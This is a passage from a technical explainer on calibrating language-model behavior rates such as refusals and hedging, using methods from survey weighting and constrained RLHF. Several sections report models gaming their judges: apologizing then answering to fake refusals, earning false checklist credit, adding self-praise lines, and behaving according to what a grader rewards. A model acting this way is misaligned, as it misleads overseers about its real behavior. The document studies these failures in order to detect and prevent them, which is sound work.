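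For Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted λ was 0.6. Smaller values broke the cost limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. On 1,024 test prompts, with separate reward and cost models as judges, the method gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the run-time methods. Safe RLHF, which trains the model under the constraint, did better still. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models). That explanation is plausible, but it is still unclear how much of the improvement a user would notice.

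The method's theory is weaker than its experimental support. Chittepu and colleagues bound the error in λ, but the bound contains a factor of about exp(80) when rewards and costs are between −1 and 1, λ is between 0 and 1, and β = 0.1. No realistic number of responses could offset that factor. Picking the best of several responses also differs from sampling from the tilted distribution, so the average cost may not equal the limit exactly.

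The constraint in this work is usually on an average. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, stress that their guarantee does not hold for each individual prompt or response, or for a different mix of prompts. A limit of 3% on refusals would still allow a model to refuse every request on some rare harmless topic. They also point out that people's choices between pairs of responses reveal only differences in reward, so a limit on an absolute score is meaningless until someone fixes the zero point. A rate based on a yes-or-no feature doesn't have this problem.

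Latham and Moharrami also give a way to check, before training, that a required minimum score is attainable. They take the policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated score on the constrained quantity, and subtract an allowance for estimation error from that policy's estimated score. If the result is still above the minimum, some policy meets the constraint with a margin.

### Which target is expensive

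The smallest divergence that meets the targets is the peak of D(λ), and each multiplier is the rate at which that divergence changes as the corresponding target moves. Chittepu and colleagues use the economists' term "shadow price" for the multiplier on a limit. In the original doubt-and-agreement example, the multiplier for doubt is 0.594, so raising the doubt target from 35% to 36% adds about 0.006 nats of divergence. If πr is the optimum of reward training with β = 0.1, that lowers reward minus penalty by about 0.0006 units.

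Prices reveal conflicts when the developer compares them with and without another target:

| Targets | Price of doubt | KL(π\*‖πr) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 35% doubt | 0.77 | 0.061 |
| 35% doubt, 45% agreement | 0.59 | 0.078 |
| 35% doubt, 65% agreement | 1.02 | 0.094 |

Lowering agreement to 45% makes doubt more common, so a smaller reward adjustment is enough to hold doubt at its target rate. The adjustment has to be larger when agreement is raised to 65%, because doubt becomes less common.

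The targets for hedging and "might" conflict much more. A target of 22% hedging on its own needs a multiplier of 0.12. Adding a target of 18% for "might" raises that multiplier to 1.45, although each rate moves by only two points. Meeting both targets requires a shift of 0.033 nats, compared with about 0.0025 if the two behaviors were independent. If a multiplier jumps like this, a developer could drop one of the targets, merge the two features or make the targets soft.

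Large multipliers can also indicate that the constraints leave little slack. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) bounds the multiplier for a single safety constraint. For any policy that satisfies the constraint with some slack, the multiplier is at most the difference in reward between the best permitted policy and that policy, divided by the slack. When every policy that meets the constraint does so only barely, the bound becomes very large, and tightening the limit slightly may greatly reduce the reward.

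Multipliers apply only to small changes, and their size depends on how the developer measures each feature. A feature scored from 0 to 100 has a multiplier a hundredth as large as it would if scored from 0 to 1, so the developer should compare multipliers for equally meaningful changes.

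## Measurement error and the behavior no constraint covers

Survey margins often come from a census, and a respondent's age is seldom in doubt. Behavior rates are less certain because the developer estimates them from a sample of responses and uses a classifier, often another language model, to identify which responses show the behavior.

Sampling error is easy to reduce by drawing more responses. If 3% of 2,000 responses are refusals, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.75 percentage points.

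Drawing more responses does not remove classifier error. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of real refusals (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of other responses (its specificity). If the true refusal rate is 3%, the classifier flags 0.90 × 3% = 2.7% of responses correctly and 0.02 × 97% = 1.9% wrongly. The measured rate is therefore 4.6%, and 42% of the flags are false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

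true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that gives (0.0464 − 0.02)/0.88 = 3%. The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. With 2,000 test responses and hand labels for 100 refusals and 500 other responses, the variance formula used by Lee and colleagues gives an interval of about ±1.7 points. Nearly all of the labeling error comes from the specificity estimate, because when a behavior is rare, most responses lack it and any of them can be falsely flagged. Most of the hand labels should therefore go to responses without the behavior.

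### Why the errors don't cancel

A developer who takes the target from π0 and measures both models with the same classifier might expect the errors to cancel. They don't, even if the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models. Suppose reward training has halved the refusal rate on one prompt, and the developer wants to restore it:

| Policy | True refusal rate | Measured rate |
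|---|---|---|
| π0 | 6% | 7.3% |
| πr | 3% | 4.6% |
| πr calibrated to a measured 7.3% | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| πr calibrated to a measured 9.8% | 6% | 9.8% |

Calibrating the classifier's label to 7.3% makes every flagged response 1.57 times as likely, including the false alarms, so the true refusal rate gets only halfway back. The correction formula misses this because it assumes a 2% false-alarm rate, which the tilt has raised to 3.2%. But the tilt treats all responses with the same label alike, so it preserves the share of flagged responses that are real refusals (58%) and the share of unflagged ones that are (0.3%). A developer who estimates those two shares for πr can calculate that the measured target should be 9.8%.

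In practice, a judge's error rates also differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one and is zero for a judge no better than chance. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying one model's correction to both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. On math questions, J differed much less between the two models.

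A judge can also detect changes well but measure levels unreliably. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared its judge with three people on 150 responses. The judge ranked the responses about as well as a person did, but it rated some kinds of response as less harmful than the people did. The paper therefore uses the judge to track changes during training and not for absolute scores, but calibrating to a fixed target requires accurate absolute scores.

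### Targets that are estimates

Survey statisticians sometimes have to calibrate one survey to totals estimated from another. The calibrated weights reproduce those totals exactly, so the usual variance formulas treat the totals as certain. Dever and Valliant (2010), in *A comparison of variance estimators for poststratification to estimated control totals*, warn that this can seriously understate the variance. They repeat the warning in *General Regression Estimation Adjusted for Undercoverage and Estimated Control Totals* (2016), but also find that calibrating to estimated totals can reduce bias.

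Opsomer and Erciulescu (2022), in *Replication variance estimation after sample-based calibration*, faced this problem with two US surveys of fishing, hunting and wildlife watching, one of which supplied totals for the other. For a single margin, their variance formula is

variance = variance of the part the margin doesn't explain + β² × variance of the estimated target,

where β is the change in the outcome per unit of the margin. Suppose refusals score 60 points lower than other responses on some quality measure. A refusal target with a standard error of 0.38 points, as in the sample of 2,000, then contributes 0.23 points to the standard error of average quality.

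Opsomer and Erciulescu recalibrate many perturbed copies of the survey, each to slightly different totals, instead of computing this formula directly. A developer can do the same by repeatedly resampling the responses from π0, recomputing the target and refitting λ. If πr refuses 1% of the time and the target is 3% ± 0.75 points, λ could be from 0.82 to 1.35.

### Satisfying the classifier without changing the behavior

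A language model can learn to produce whatever the classifier flags, whereas survey respondents don't get older when a statistician gives older people more weight. If the classifier looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" near the start of a response, a model can raise its measured refusal rate by apologizing and then answering anyway.

KL divergence offers little protection against a policy that reaches the measured rate through false alarms. In the example above, the exact tilt to a measured 9.8% has a KL(π‖πr) of 0.023 nats. A policy could reach the same measured rate by producing only more false alarms, at 0.044 nats, while its true refusal rate fell to 2.8%. The tilt is still the optimum, but a difference of 0.02 nats may not be enough to keep a network from learning false alarms if they are easier to learn.

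The children's-story experiment had a loophole of this kind. A story that left the character's sex unclear scored zero, which was also the target average, so a model that always left it unclear would have met the target exactly. The detector looked for a pronoun at the start of the second sentence, then for a title or a recognizable first name in the first. In Smith and colleagues' sample stories, the original model calls both the doctor and the lawyer Ben. A calibrated model calls both Sam and later refers to both as "he". Two stories are too few to show that the model learned to exploit the detector, and the reported imbalance leaves out characters whose sex the detector couldn't determine. But a detector that checked the whole story would have been safer.

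Models trained to score well with a judge exploit its mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a judge that gave credit for each item on a checklist. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check the items that had newly earned credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. A better judge therefore reduces the problem considerably but doesn't eliminate it, and error rates measured before training can be badly out of date afterwards.

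Those results depend on other models to identify the errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) instead used an exact program to score every output while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on scores from a degraded version of that program. With one of the degraded versions, the model ended every replication run with a lower true reward than a control trained on the exact score, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs.

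Checking the result with a stronger judge may not be enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that some policies trained against small reasoning judges also scored very well with the larger model that had taught those judges, by producing misleading outputs. The same approach worked on GPT-4.1. Cruder tricks are easier to stop. The model trained in *AdvancedIF* (2025) added lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and in that paper's experiments, adding checklist items against such self-praise solved the problem.

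All of these experiments tried to raise a score as far as possible, and Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty. Calibration stops at a target and penalizes distance from πr, so it should put less pressure on the classifier. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gives some indirect support for staying close to πr. With a judge rigged to accept every math answer outside the required box, training began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. A policy that gave only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples never exploited it. Text that triggers a false alarm may likewise be too rare for training to reinforce if πr almost never produces it.

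Even an accurate classifier may measure behavior that occurs only when the model expects grading. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that a grader rewarded a certain coding style and the developer wanted the opposite, and the other set reversed the two. The difference between the copies' behavior showed how strongly the model followed the grader. For versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, this difference grew during reward training. In two tests of honesty, the behavior of the version from late in training depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may change only the model's beliefs about what graders reward. A calibrated rate could then hold in tests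 but not in use.

### Prompts and groups outside the targets

A model with an overall refusal rate of 3% could refuse 1% of requests in English and 41% of requests in other languages, if those other languages make up 5% of requests. Classifier error rates can vary just as much between groups. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which corrects a judge's biases group by group, cautions that the method may not protect groups missing from the human-labeled data.

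Separate targets control the groups on the developer's list, but training can still affect groups that are not on it. Smith and colleagues balanced eight professions in the children's stories, then tested six held-out professions with about 10,000 stories each. Four of the six became significantly more balanced and two less balanced.

The prompts differed only in the profession, which should have made it easier for the correction to carry over. The two failures may have occurred because the model learned a general shift towards one sex, which would help professions that leaned the other way and overcorrect the rest. Six professions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the failures show that a developer can't assume a correction will extend even to very similar prompts.

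### Choosing what to constrain

In surveys, the choice of margins can matter much more than the choice of weighting method. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested this for Pew Research Center in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, using over 30,000 interviews from volunteer online panels. They compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys and found an average bias of 8.4 percentage points before weighting.

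They tried raking, two more elaborate methods and combinations of the three. Each method used either basic demographics alone or demographics plus political variables, such as party and voter registration. Adding the political variables removed another 1.4 points of bias, while none of the alternatives beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Even the best procedure left about 6 points of bias. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews narrowed the average margin of error from ±1.8 to ±0.5 points, but the bias after raking stayed at 6.3 points.

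The added political variables helped most on related questions. For political engagement, weighting on demographics removed 2.9 of the 22.3 points of bias, and weighting on demographics and the political variables together removed 11.7. For personal finances, the political variables made the estimates slightly worse. No government survey measures party or ideology, so the targets for those variables were estimates from other surveys. A relevant variable can therefore be more useful than an irrelevant one with an exact target, even if its own target is an estimate.

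The best candidates for constraints on a language model are behaviors that changed between π0 and πr and that affect something the developer cares about. Mahmoud and colleagues show what can happen to qualities that nobody lists. Even after training with the stronger judge, evaluators who used the checklist preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original. The responses had become more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. (All of these evaluators were language models.)

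Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025) point out in *Making Online Polls More Accurate* that raking can also leave combinations of variables wrong, because it matches each variable separately. A developer who controls refusal rates by topic and by language might still have a model that refuses far too many medical questions in Spanish.

Sensitivity analysis estimates how much an omitted variable could matter. Hartman and Huang (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, compare the weights in use, w, with the ideal weights that would also account for that variable. With weights that average one, the bias in the average of an outcome Y is

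ρ · √(var(Y) · var(w) · R² / (1 − R²)).

R² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the error in w, and ρ is the correlation between that error and the outcome. The developer can measure var(Y) and var(w) but has to make assumptions about ρ and R².

For a language model, the ideal weights would also meet a target that the developer left out. In the doubt-and-agreement example, var(w) is about 0.18. Suppose 80% of the responses are factually correct, so var(Y) is 0.16. If ρ is 0.3 and R² is 0.2, leaving out the target shifts accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. With the same ρ and an R² of 0.5, the shift is about 5 points.

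Hartman and Huang choose plausible values by comparing the omitted variable with ones they observed. In a 2020 Michigan poll, raking reduced the Democratic lead from 7.3 to 4.6 points, and the actual margin was 2.8. They ask how strong an omitted factor, such as interest in politics, would have to be to change who leads. A developer can likewise drop each existing target in turn, refit the weights and see how much the outcomes change. If a behavior has a classifier but no agreed target, the developer can try several targets and see whether the outcomes differ.

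### Whose rate should be the target?

Survey weights are meant to match one real population, but the right target for a model depends on what the model should resemble. In stories written by Smith and colleagues' original model, 18% of lawyers were women. Women made up 41% of US attorneys in 2024, and the experiment's target was parity. For that one prompt, an exact tilt to 41% would require a KL(π*‖πr) of 0.14 nats, compared with 0.26 for parity. Parity may suit children's stories, but a simulation of the legal profession should probably use 41%.

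The rate under π0 is the easiest target to obtain, and it works if reward training changed the behavior only by accident. But reward training is often meant to change behavior. If π0 refused too many harmless chemistry questions and reward training fixed that, restoring the old refusal rate would undo the improvement.

Human behavior provides a standard from outside the model. A developer could measure how often doctors express doubt when answering the same medical questions as the model. However, doctors differ in how often they express doubt, and a model that knows less than they do should express it more often.

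A written specification usually defines when a model should refuse, not how often. Reviewers can turn it into a rate by applying it to a sample of prompts. If it calls for refusing 80 of 2,000, the target is 4%, but only for that mix of prompts. The reviewers then know which 80 requests the model should refuse, and a single overall rate discards that information. It would be better to set a target near 100% for those requests and near zero for the rest, or to train on correct responses directly. Overall rates make more sense for verbal tics or the sex of fictional characters, where each response may be fine but the overall pattern is a problem.

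It is hard to set a target rate for agreement with the user because users are often right. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that overall preference scores can fail to separate sycophancy from helpfulness, and recommends testing cases in which agreeing is predictably wrong. The target rate for those cases can be close to zero, without anyone having to decide how agreeable a model should be in general.

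### Correcting the rate or repairing the reward

If a faulty reward caused the change, removing that reward requires no target and can also prevent side effects that nobody measured. In the goblin case, targets for "goblin" and "gremlin" would have done nothing about the raccoons and pigeons. *ARES* (2026) takes this approach with unsafe responses. It uses a judge to find failures, repairs the reward model, and then trains the policy on the repaired reward, so the policy never trains directly on the judge's verdicts.

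Developers often find the cause of a behavior change late. By the time OpenAI traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward, GPT-5.5 was already in training. Other changes don't come from a faulty reward. The arithmetic reward that reduced refusals in Lu and colleagues' models was correct, so there was no faulty reward to remove. In such cases, the developer has to add training on refusals or correct the rate.

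Calibration can also hide the evidence that would lead a developer to the cause of a changed rate. OpenAI investigated because people noticed the word "goblin" appearing more often. If an automatic correction had kept the word at its old rate, the faulty reward might have stayed in place and continued to affect other behavior. A developer who calibrates routinely should therefore record the multipliers for each model version. If a behavior needs a much larger multiplier than before to reach the same target, something in training is probably pushing its rate further away, and the developer should look for the cause even though the final rate looks normal.

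### Checks before and after training

- Hand-label responses from π0, πr and the trained model, because the classifier may have different error rates on each. Fiedler recommends reporting J for every model, along with the differences between models and their confidence intervals. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that one correction suits both models, but an interval far from zero shows that it doesn't.
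- Measure the final rates with a second classifier that played no part in training, preferably from a different model family. People should then read a sample of the responses on which the two classifiers disagree, and some on which they agree, since one trick can fool both.
- Compare the trained model with what the weights predict. Calibrated weights on stored responses from πr give the expected rate of every measured behavior under π*, including those without a target. In the doubt-and-agreement example, they predict that about 64 responses in 1,000 will show both behaviors. If the trained model produces 120, it has met the targets in some other way.
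- Break the rates down by topic, language and user group, and include kinds of prompt that were not part of the calibration. Each group needs its own sample, because 200 responses give an interval of about ±2.4 points around a rate of 3%.
- Repeat the measurements on prompts that look like ordinary use and give no hint of a grader. If the rates differ from those in the original test and the requests are otherwise similar, the model may be responding to the test itself.
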